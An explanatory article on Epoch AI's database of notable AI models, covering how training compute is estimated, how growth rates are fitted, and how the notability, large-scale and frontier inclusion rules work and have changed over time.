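# Databases of notable AI models and their inclusion criteria

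## What the databases are and the measures they use

A database of notable AI models is a public table of machine-learning systems. Each row describes one trained model, and the columns give its developer, release date, size and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers use these tables to measure how fast AI training is growing and to compare the output of companies and countries. The largest comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute started in 2021, and many of the figures that newspapers, scholars and governments quote on these subjects come from it.

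No database can cover every AI model, because universities and companies train far more than anyone could document, and companies keep some of theirs private. The compilers therefore have to decide which models to include, and any growth rate or national count computed from their table applies only to those models.

### One row of the table

Epoch AI explains its fields using the entry for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as an example. The table below lists ten of the database's roughly thirty columns and the share of rows in which each is filled in.

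| Field | Entry for Llama 2-70B | Rows with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Meta AI | 98% |
| Country | United States | 98% |
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | almost 100% |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
| Training compute | about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 38% |
| Training hardware | Nvidia A100 chips | 32% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Training cost | about $1.1 million (2023 dollars) | 6% |
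| Confidence | Confident | 95% |
| Reasons for notability | Historical significance, significant use, citations, training cost | 30% |

The last field is blank in 70% of rows because Epoch AI does not class those models as notable, whereas a blank under training compute means Epoch AI has no figure.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts by trial and correction on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI counts a multiplication with an addition attached as two FLOP, and counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. For old models that calculated in whole numbers, it counts those operations instead. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a separate unit that measures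 the speed of a chip.

Developers often leave the compute figure out of their papers, and Epoch AI then has to estimate it. The notes attached to the Llama 2-70B record show how, by two routes. The first starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at its theoretical peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they reached 40% of it:

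1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The second route ignores the chips and counts the work. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which makes six in all. Llama 2-70B read 2 trillion tokens once:

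6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9% although the calculations share no inputs, which is reassuring. However, the first result depends on the assumed utilisation of 40%. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%, which would give a result between 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The label "Confident" covers a wider range. It means that Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the true value being within a factor of three of the recorded one.

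### From fifteen systems to several thousand

The work behind the database began with OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted 15 systems, beginning with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew wide attention to neural networks. They chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. OpenAI left important results that had needed little compute out of the trend and listed them in an appendix. These included *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that later language models are based on. The appendix lists it at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second sustained for a day). A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959 with ten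 older papers.

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón began a broader list in 2021 with Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It covered 139 systems, the earliest from 1952, and recorded their parameter counts, partly because papers usually state the number or give enough detail to calculate it. The three researchers called their test of notability subjective and offered readers $5 for each mistake or missing system reported, up to $600 in total.

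Compute returned as the main measure a year later in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which assembled 123 "milestone" systems, partly from three existing collections. It counted only the final training run of each system, since papers seldom report the trial runs that precede it. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) used parameter counts for 238 notable models to study model size. It noted that parameter counts, unlike compute, are usually straightforward to determine. The choice of measure therefore affects which models a study can include.

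The 2022 compute dataset grew into the present database. Epoch AI announced an expansion to over 700 notable models after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In June 2024 it opened a data hub with separate collections of over 800 notable models and over 180 very large ones. According to its changelog, Epoch AI widened the documentation in July 2025 from notable models to every model it had recorded. The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 in late November.

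Most of the increase from 800 to 3,731 models comes from a change of scope. Only the 1,128 notable models are comparable with the older lists. The rest include models that staff found while studying other subjects, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology, so the total is a poor guide to how many models the world produces.

### Four overlapping subsets

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) divides the collection into subsets that users can view separately.

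| Subset | Rule | Models, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every model that Epoch AI has recorded | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one test of citations, training cost, use, performance or historical importance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | At least 10^23 FLOP of training compute | 521, including possible cases |
| Frontier | Among the top 10 by training compute at release | 138 |

The count of 138 frontier models comes from Epoch AI's guide to the fields, which still gives the rule as the top 5, as did Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* in April 2025. The main database page now gives the top 10, so the count may not match the current rule.

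One model can belong to several subsets. Llama 2-70B is notable and large-scale, but its frontier field is blank. AlexNet is notable but not large-scale. OpenAI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 1/200,000 of the large-scale threshold. A growth rate for training compute is therefore incomplete without the subset it covers.

### Who relies on the data

The notable subset has the widest audience. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses it to count notable models by country, including 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. The report warns that the dataset is not a census and that readers should treat trends as patterns within the dataset, but people who cite the numbers seldom repeat this warning. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an interactive chart built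 on a copy of the data from 26 November 2026, lets readers separate the compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated.

Regulators have a more direct interest, because some rules now depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's published answers on the Act put the cost of a model at that threshold at tens of millions of euros, citing Epoch AI. The EU's guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP to help define a general-purpose model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Epoch AI uses the same figure as its threshold for large-scale models. Sevilla, who helped start the 2021 list, also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) with Erben, Negele and colleagues, a study for the Commission's Joint Research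 Centre.

Compute thresholds create a need to forecast how many models will exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That range is wide enough to matter to a regulator planning its staffing. Such forecasts are based on records of past models and their compute, so gaps in those records carry over into the forecasts.

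### Orders of magnitude, growth rates and doubling times

The models in these databases differ so much in compute that, on a linear scale, all but the newest would appear close to zero, so researchers use logarithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one unit of the base-10 logarithm. AlexNet, at 5 × 10^17 FLOP, has a logarithm of 17.7, and Llama 2-70B, at 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, has one of 23.9, a difference of 6.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6 million.

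If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the models lie along a straight line:

log10(C) = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope in orders of magnitude per year. A regression chooses the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible in total. The slope then converts into two more familiar measures:

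yearly growth factor = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.6 means growth of 10^0.6 ≈ 4x a year, or a doubling time of 3.61 / 0.6 ≈ 6 months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper on regulation with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, gives both the annual growth rate and the doubling time for the recent trend in Epoch AI's notable models.

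| Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0x | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 6.3x | 4.5 months |
| 1.0 | 10x | 3.6 months |

Rounding a slope can hide a large difference in growth. Slopes of 0.55 and 0.65 both round to about 0.6, but they correspond to growth of 3.5x and 4.5x a year. Over five years, the second yields more than three times as much total growth as the first.

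The choice of models matters even more. A line from AlexNet (September 2012) to Llama 2-70B (July 2023) rises 6.2 orders of magnitude in compute over 10.8 years. That is a slope of 0.57 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of about 3.8x a year. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2-70B and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used nearly eight orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet. If the line ends at GPT-4 instead, the slope is roughly 0.75 and growth exceeds 5x a year.

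A regression over hundreds of models is steadier than a line through two, but it gives every model the same weight, so the line falls well below the largest systems. If every compute estimate were double the true value, the whole line would move up by 0.3 on a base-10 log scale and the growth rate would stay the same. An error or omission that becomes more common over time changes the slope. For example, if a list gradually omitted more of the largest new models, growth would appear to slow even if it were not slowing.

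Published slopes usually come with a range. Sevilla and colleagues calculated theirs with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from their list, with repeats allowed, and fitting a line to each. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for error. Their range is the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. It reflects chance variation among the listed models and uncertainty about their compute. But every sample comes from the same list, so models the selection rule excluded cannot widen the range.

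## The tests for calling a model notable

A model must meet three requirements to enter Epoch AI's database. Staff then check it against a list of notability tests, and it joins the notable subset if it passes any of them. Epoch AI recommends that subset for data analysis, so the tests affect most of the growth rates and national counts that people quote. In late November 2026, the database held 2,603 models without a notability label.

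### Entry requirements

Epoch AI listed the requirements on its inclusion page in June 2026. A model must meet all three:

- Reliable documentation shows that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning.
- The model has a learning component, which rules out algorithms that people wrote entirely by hand.
- Someone actually trained the model, which rules out designs that exist only on paper.

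Epoch AI prefers a model to be documented in a journal article, conference paper, preprint or technical report, but accepts an announcement or a news story where nothing better exists. The database can therefore include a chatbot that a company describes only in a blog post, but not a model that a company trains for its own use and never mentions.

None of the requirements concerns a model's size, quality or influence. A well-documented student project could meet them, but a chess program with handwritten rules would not, even if it beat every human player. Far more models meet the requirements than the database contains, and the rest are missing because nobody has added them.

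Entry requirements were once stricter. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues also expected a system to advance the state of the art, meaning the best existing result on its task. By 2024, that condition had become one of the notability tests. For entry, the 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required only documentation, a learning component and three completed fields: a name, a date and the time of the last edit, which the software filled in automatically.

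### Citations

A model passes the citation test if its paper has more than 5,000 citations. Epoch AI takes the counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and looks them up by hand on Google Scholar when Semantic Scholar has none. In 2024, a script updated the counts once a month. A model can therefore qualify years after its paper was published, so the list of notable models from 2020 may still grow.

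The citation test is the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can look up a citation count. It works well for research that other researchers build on. It can't be applied to a commercial model with no paper, and only 1,484 rows, or 40% of the database, have a citation count. It also puts models from small fields at a disadvantage. A weather model could change how forecasters work and still fall short of 5,000 citations, because fewer people write papers about weather forecasting than about language models.

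Citations also go to papers, not individual models, and one paper may introduce several models. The Llama 2 paper, which had 16,911 citations in Epoch AI's record, describes a family of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, plus versions tuned for conversation. Someone who cites it may have used the smallest model, or may only be discussing Meta's safety methods. The count doesn't show which, so the full total could be credited to every model in the family. Epoch AI limits this effect by favoring the version that used the most compute.

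### Training cost

An expensive training run is enough to make a model notable, whatever the result. Epoch AI sets the minimum at $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater:

minimum cost = max($1 million, 0.01 × cost of the costliest model)

The two amounts are equal when the costliest model costs $100 million. If it costs more, the minimum is 1% of that model's cost. The table applies the rule to Llama 2-70B, whose training cost Epoch AI puts at $1,102,561.

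| Cost of the costliest model | 1% of that cost | Minimum to qualify | Would Llama 2-70B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | No |

A fixed minimum becomes easier to reach as budgets rise. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, and $4.6 million for GPT-3, the 2020 language model. Few projects spent that much at the time. The 1% rule keeps the test selective by admitting only models that cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive one.

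A drawback is that the minimum depends on the cost of a single model, which may have to be estimated because companies seldom publish what their largest training runs cost. If Epoch AI lowered its figure for the costliest model from $500 million to $300 million, the minimum would drop from $5 million to $3 million, and every model that cost between $3 million and $5 million would then pass.

"To date" could also mean either the day a model came out or the day someone applies the test. Under the second reading, Llama 2-70B fails once the most expensive model costs more than about $110 million, which has probably happened. At Llama 2-70B's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $136 million, and by April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true costs could be lower. Llama 2-70B still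 had its training-cost label in November 2026, so either Epoch AI compares each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release, or it has not rechecked the old labels.

The cost figure covers electricity and a share of the chips' purchase price, but not salaries. Training a model more efficiently lowers its cost and so makes it less likely to qualify. Even a very large model can fail the cost test, because at Llama 2-70B's prices, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the threshold for a large-scale model.

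Missing data limit the test further. Only 225 rows have a cost figure, so at least 903 notable models have no recorded cost. Those models either passed a different test or got the cost label from a judgement that readers can't check against a number.

Models well below the frontier don't meet this test, so they can qualify only through citations, users or a record result. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the notable subset is therefore likely to miss many models that used orders of magnitude less compute than the leaders. This makes its forecasts of how many models will pass a given threshold closer to lower bounds.

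### Monthly users

A model is also notable if it has more than one million monthly active users. This test suits commercial products, which may reach millions of people without a paper or a published training cost.

A model's user count is hard to find because companies usually report how many people use a product rather than a model, and a chatbot may run several models at once or replace one with another mid-month. Users of downloadable models are even harder to count, because no single company can track them all. Llama 2-70B has the label for significant use even though Meta released it for others to run on their own machines. The database has no column for user numbers, so readers can tell that Epoch AI considers the model widely used, but not how many people use it.

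It is also unclear who counts as a user. A model that ranks search results or filters spam may affect a billion people who don't know it exists. The 2022 version of the test would have covered such a model more easily, since Sevilla and colleagues asked only whether a system had been "deployed in a notable context". The present wording is more exact but fits chatbots better than it fits models inside other software.

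### State of the art

To pass this test, a model must probably have outperformed every other model of its time on a task that Epoch AI considers to be of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a top result on a recognised benchmark, a standard set of problems on which researchers compare models. A benchmark counts as recognised if any of these is true:

- It has at least 100 citations.
- At least three research groups have made ten or more submissions to it in total.
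- A reputable peer-reviewed venue has published a paper in which the benchmark is a key result.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. If a university team publishes a new benchmark at a good conference, together with a model that scores highest on it, the benchmark already counts as recognised, and the model may qualify before anyone else has tried the problems. Staff can still object that the task is not of genuine interest, but that is a matter of judgement.

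Cheap models are most likely to qualify as notable by achieving the best result on a benchmark. A small network that reads one kind of medical scan better than any other model can qualify even if it cost only a few hundred dollars to train. The number of notable models therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks researchers create. If they split one task into five, up to five models can qualify by having the best result on one of them.

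A model that comes a close second on every benchmark does not earn the state-of-the-art label. Llama 2-70B seems to be an example. Its developers reported that their chat models outperformed other open-source ones on most of the benchmarks they tried. Epoch AI gave the 70B model four notability labels, but not the one for state of the art, which suggests that leading the open models was not enough.

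When a field has no standard benchmark, Epoch AI may accept a comparison on another kind of database, a high-quality study of which model users prefer, or a convincing demonstration of what the model can do. Its example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind, which was compared with other forecasting models on a database of weather records that nobody had set up as a benchmark. Excluding GraphCast for that reason would have been hard to defend, but the exception means that deciding whether a model is "state of the art" takes some judgment.

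### Historical significance and staff discretion

Epoch AI accepts models that marked a significant advance in the history of AI, even if they held no record. A test of performance alone would leave out early neural networks, which often performed worse than rival methods but mattered because later researchers built on them. Evidence of a model's historical significance may come from textbooks, review articles or citations in the papers of later notable models.

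That last kind of evidence is partly circular, because the case for flagging a model is stronger when Epoch AI has already flagged more of its descendants. Ideas that were not taken up for decades, or that influenced work outside the database, produce less of this evidence. Recent models can also be labeled historically significant, including Llama 2-70B, which came out in 2023.

Under the remaining test, staff may flag any model that they consider at least as notable as those that pass the other tests. Epoch AI's example is a model on the Pareto frontier of cost-efficiency for an important task, which means that no other model performs better for the same money or as well for less. Staff can include such a model even though it may hold no performance record and its low cost would count against it under the cost test.

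Users of the data cannot tell when staff have chosen a model as notable at their discretion. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's guide to the fields lists five allowed labels for the notability column, and none of them is for discretion. A model chosen this way must therefore have either a label for another test or one missing from the guide.

### Four worked examples

Epoch AI illustrates its rules with two accepted and two rejected works. The table separates the entry requirements from the notability tests, while Epoch AI's own version combines them under the question "Include?".

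| Work | Entry requirements | Notability tests | Epoch AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* | Meets them | Passes on citations and state of the art | Yes |
| Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator | Meets them | Passes on historical significance | Yes |
| *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* | Fails, because it has no trained model | Do not apply | No |
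| *Scaling scaling laws with board games* | Appears to meet them | Passes none | No |

*Human-level control*, the simplest of the four, is DeepMind's 2015 paper on a network that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It documents a trained model, has more than 5,000 citations and set a new standard for programs that play games on their own.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, produced two early works on neural-analog systems, and Epoch AI includes only one of them. In the early 1950s he built the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC), one of the first neural systems that learned. It has no paper of its own, but Epoch AI accepts other sources as confirmation that it existed and includes it. Minsky's doctoral thesis, *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems and Its Application to the Brain-Model Problem*, is also historically significant,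 but Epoch AI rejects it because it presents no trained model.

*Scaling scaling laws with board games* is a 2021 study of how the performance of game-playing models changes with training compute. It clearly isn't notable, because its models were small, the paper is not highly cited, and its author was not trying to set a record. But it is documented and involved training models that learn, so by the rules as written it belongs in the database without a notability label, alongside the 2,603 others.

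The "No" in Epoch AI's table makes sense only if inclusion means inclusion among the notable models. It may be left over from earlier practice. The column now called "Notability criteria" was called "Inclusion criteria" until October 2023, according to the guide's edit history. Until July 2025, Epoch AI documented only its notable models. Readers who take the table literally will conclude that the database is more selective than it is.

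### How the tests changed

The tests have become more numerical since 2022, and staff have gained an explicit power to make exceptions.

| Version | Citations | Training cost | Use | Role of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | Over 1,000 | No test | Deployed in a notable context | Historical importance; subjective selection of models from 2020 on |
| 2024 guide | Over 1,000 | No test | Significant use | Historical relevance |
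| Rules quoted in April 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million | Over 1 million monthly users | "Indisputable" historical significance |
| Inclusion page, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | $1 million or 1% of the costliest model, whichever is greater | Over 1 million monthly users | Equivalent historical significance; staff discretion |

All four versions also have a test for advancing the state of the art.

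Sevilla and colleagues used "subjective selection" for models from 2020 onwards because they found it harder to judge recent work by their other criteria. The method behind their list of 123 systems therefore became looser in the middle of the period whose growth most interested readers.

Epoch AI added the cost test during 2024. The guide, last recorded as edited in February of that year, did not include it, but by October Epoch AI was naming high training costs among its reasons for selecting a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* quoted rules in April 2025 that set the cost threshold at a flat $1 million. Between then and June 2026, Epoch AI multiplied the citation threshold by five, tied the cost test to the most expensive model, and added staff discretion to the list of tests.

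The new threshold of 5,000 citations is unlikely to be a typing error, because it appears twice on the inclusion page, in the list of tests and in the explanation of why DeepMind's Atari paper qualifies. Yet the front page of the database gave 1,000 citations in April 2026 and still did in late July, more than a month after the inclusion page gave 5,000. The July front page also had two conflicting descriptions of a notable model. One repeats the four tests of the 2024 guide and omits cost. The other, an answer already present in September 2025, includes a cost of over one million dollars but omits the 1% rule.

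Epoch AI's changelog doesn't account for the difference. As of 25 May 2026 it had three entries, the latest from July 2025. They cover a new column order in the table and a clarification of the rule for frontier models, but no change to the citation or cost tests. Epoch AI might have raised the thresholds in the three weeks between 25 May and the June inclusion page. If it raised them earlier, it left a fivefold change in one of the notability tests out of the changelog.

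Outdated descriptions have spread to research that uses the data. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt large AI models, began with a snapshot of 2,100 models from Epoch AI. It describes the selection rules in wording close to that of 2022, mentioning 1,000 citations and "subjective criteria for newer models". It also states that most of the models meet at least one criterion of significance. That was true of the early lists, which held only notable systems, but by November 2026 only 30% of the models in the whole database met one. The study selected its models using its own definition, so the error probably did little damage there. It would matter more to a researcher who took the whole database to be a list of important models.

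It is unclear whether Epoch AI retested its older entries. Its public documentation describes one review of the notability column, done in October 2023 to find systems that staff had missed. Such a search would add labels but have no reason to remove them. According to the guide, Epoch AI also hoped to include every system that had "ever met" the criteria, which suggests that a model was meant to stay notable once it had qualified. The documentation includes the 5,000-citation rule but does not announce a later review alongside it.

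If the old labels remain, the notable subset mixes two standards. A model whose paper had 2,000 citations could have qualified in early 2025 but would fail the citation test today. Readers can check whether the old labels remain by selecting the models in the published file whose only label is "Highly cited" and counting those with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations. A large number would mean that Epoch AI kept its earlier decisions, and close to none would suggest that it retested the older models. The total number of notable models wouldn't show this, because new additions could hide removals.

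### Judgement and fixed rules

The main argument for using judgement is that a model's importance often becomes clear before there are numbers to show it. Papers need time to collect citations, so a strict citation rule would exclude almost all academic models from the most recent years. Many commercial models have no paper to cite and no published cost, and their owners may not say how many people use them. Fixed rules also can't cover new kinds of achievement in advance. A list of tests from 2022, for example, didn't cover a model whose main merit was doing an important job very cheaply.

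Nobody outside Epoch AI can reproduce its judgements about which models are notable. Two researchers who apply a threshold of 5,000 citations to the same data will get the same list, but they probably won't agree on which models are historically significant. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues called their own criteria "fairly subjective" and warned that the systems people consider notable tend to be large and recent. A preference for such systems can affect an estimated growth rate even if every individual choice looks reasonable.

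Governments now make the problem more serious by treating the label as an award. On 11 August 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced that all four teams in a national project to build Korean AI models had appeared on Epoch AI's notable list, according to a note by the South Korean law firm Shin & Kim, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The government supplies the teams with chips and data, and eliminates some in contests every six months. Shin & Kim present the list as one of the main measures of how competitive countries and companies are in AI.

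The teams developed those models in the first half of 2026, so the models can hardly have gathered 5,000 citations by August. They must have qualified through cost, use, performance or staff judgement. Nothing suggests the decisions were wrong, but when a ministry publicises the result, it matters whether a rival country's engineers could check the reasons.

Applying fixed rules still takes some judgement, because someone must estimate the training cost, decide whether a benchmark tests anything of interest and work out which model a product's users are using. An estimate can also be too imprecise to show whether a model meets a threshold. Epoch AI labels some of its compute figures "Likely", which means they may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If a cost estimate depends on such a figure, a model recorded at $2 million may have cost $200,000, well below the minimum.

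Choosing models for a catalogue of important models takes judgement, since readers would rightly expect it to include GraphCast, but measuring a growth rate requires a rule that stays the same from year to year. One dataset could serve both purposes if each notability label showed the date of the decision and the version of the rules used, and if discretionary choices had their own label. Analysts could then calculate a trend with and without those models. At present they can filter by the five existing labels, but a model that staff added at their discretion may have any of them.

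## Selecting models by training compute and counting their versions

Epoch AI selects models for its large-scale and frontier subsets by training compute alone. The large-scale threshold stays at 10^23 FLOP, while the frontier threshold rises as training runs grow. An outsider can apply either rule and get the same list as Epoch AI if they agree on each model's training compute and on which versions of a model count separately.

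### The fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold, a model's inclusion depends only on its own training compute. If Epoch AI misses one model above the threshold, the count is one too low, but every other entry is still correct.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP becomes less demanding as the largest models grow. Epoch AI treats GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020, as the largest model of its time, so a large-scale model then needed at least a third of the largest model's compute. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in the database estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). From then on, a model could qualify with less than a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

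Models near the threshold of 10^23 FLOP are hard to classify. A "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10^22 FLOP may be wrong by a factor of three, so the true value could be 1.5 × 10^23. Epoch AI keeps doubtful cases in the subset and names the column "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP", so some of the 521 models probably used less than that.

The same difficulty arises at 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's presumption of systemic risk begins. Epoch AI's list of models above that level includes Pangu Ultra, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameters and data, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 from its benchmark scores. If the estimate for Pangu Ultra is more than 10% too high, the model is actually below the threshold. The list gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI included because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

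### The running top N

The frontier rule compares each model only with those that came before it:

1. Sort all models with known compute by release date.
2. For each model, count the earlier models that used more compute.
3. Keep the model if that count is less than N.

In symbols, with t for release date and C for training compute, model i stays if

number of models j with t_j < t_i and C_j > C_i is less than N

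Later models don't affect whether a model counts as frontier, so one that was at the frontier in 2015 still counts, however small it is by today's standards. The table applies the rule with N = 2 to five invented models. The last column shows the results without a record of model C.

| Model | Release | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Earlier models with more compute | Kept? | Kept if C is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
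| A | January 2021 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | May 2021 | 1 | 1 (A) | Yes | Yes |
| C | October 2021 | 10 | 0 | Yes | Not recorded |
| D | March 2022 | 5 | 1 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| E | August 2022 | 4 | 2 (C and D) | No | Yes |

Model B has the least compute of the five but still qualifies, because only one model precedes it. The first N entries always qualify for this reason. In a database that starts in the 1950s, this affects only a few historic machines, but it matters more in studies of shorter periods. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), for example, covers models released between October 2015 and December 2023. An analyst studying such a period should rank the models before cutting the data, because otherwise the first ten models in the period qualify however little compute they used.

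Leaving out B changes nothing for the other four. In general, leaving out a model that fails the test doesn't change the result for any other model. The failing model has at least N larger predecessors, and any smaller model released later has those same predecessors, so it fails too. Epoch AI can therefore miss thousands of small models and still have a correct frontier list.

Leaving out C does cause an error, because Model E then has only one larger predecessor and is wrongly included. The list still contains four models, so the omission can't be detected from its length, but its largest entry has half the compute it should. Later entries are affected until N recorded models exceed the missing model's compute. Developers therefore distort this subset most when they keep the compute of their largest models secret.

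Release dates can also affect the order. When Epoch AI knows only the year, it enters 1 July, and when it knows the month but not the day, it enters the 15th. Two models from the same year may so be in the wrong order, but this matters only if one of them is close to the cut-off.

Epoch AI adopted the running top 10 in its 2024 article on compute growth, replacing a rule that selected models whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year window. Epoch AI had chosen 0.76 because the selected models matched its researchers' idea of a frontier model.

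Under that rule, small models do affect which models qualify. Suppose the five models in a window have logarithms of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the cut-off is roughly 23.1 and only the largest model qualifies. If Epoch AI then adds five small models with logarithms of 20, the mean falls to 21 and the standard deviation stays at about 1.4. The cut-off drops to about 22.1, and the model at 23 joins the frontier even though the data on the larger models hasn't changed.

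Another option is to set the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of that run's compute. Under this rule, a single extreme model can disqualify others. In the invented example, D and E both pass with C at 10 × 10^24 FLOP, but both would fail if C had used ten times as much. The running top 2 would stay the same, because C takes up one place however large it is. Such outliers also occur in real data. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred estimate of recent frontier growth because they distorted the trend.

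### Top 5 or top 10

Epoch AI has published two values of N. Its 2024 article and its overview of the database in June 2026 both used the top 10. The main database page still gave the top 10 in late July, but Epoch AI had changed it to the top 5 by 23 November. Epoch AI also gives the top 5 in *Records*, its guide to the fields, and in *Downloads*, where it offers the frontier file, so that file should contain a top-5 list.

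However, the number of rows makes a recent change of rule unlikely. Malik (2026) counted 137 frontier models in March 2026 in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a University of Calgary student report, and the guide to the fields gave 138 in late November. A running top 5 includes only some of the models in a running top 10, so a switch from 10 to 5 should have shortened the file. Epoch AI probably changed the description but not the selection.

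It is still unclear which value the file has used all along. A reader could find out by counting, for each frontier model, the earlier models with more compute. Counts between 5 and 9 would suggest a top-10 rule, although a few could also occur if Epoch AI had revised old compute estimates without updating the frontier labels.

The choice of N in a top-N list makes little difference to growth rates, which Epoch AI found to be between 5.2x and 5.4x a year for every N from 5 to 20. It matters more for a count of frontier models by country or company, because a top-10 list can include developers that a top-5 list leaves out.

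### What counts as one model

Companies usually release models in families. A family may include several sizes of one design, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), and versions of the finished model trained further for conversation or reasoning. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* prioritizes the version trained with the most compute and includes others if they are notable in their own right.

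Meta released Llama 2, for example, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and trained each size on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, the three runs took about 8.4 × 10^22, 1.6 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 therefore adds one model to the large-scale subset if only the largest version counts, and two if every size does. In a regression, including all three versions would also give Llama 2 three times the weight of a model released in one size, and the average of their training compute on a log scale would be only about a quarter of the largest version's.

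An earlier version of the database handled this with a column called "Exclude". Epoch AI entered 1 there for smaller members of a model family, which kept them out of statistical analyses and the public view of notable systems, though their rows stayed in the database. The current guide to the fields doesn't mention the column, but *API Access* from DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, shows that the frontier file still had it in March 2026. DataHub listed no such column for the other three files, so their users have to find and remove smaller family members themselves.

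Post-trained variants, which are made by training an existing model further, raise a different problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes a base model's compute in the training compute of any model built on it. A company that used 10^21 FLOP to adapt Llama 2-70B would have a large-scale model of about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it from Meta's original training. Ten light adaptations of the record holder could fill a running top 10 and exclude every smaller rival.

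Many models in the database could be double counted in this way. In November 2026, 709 models, or 19%, had a base model listed, but only 260 had a figure for the compute used in further training, so for many variants readers can't separate that compute from the base model's. To avoid counting the same training costs twice, Cottier and colleagues dropped any model that was a fine-tuned version of another listed model.

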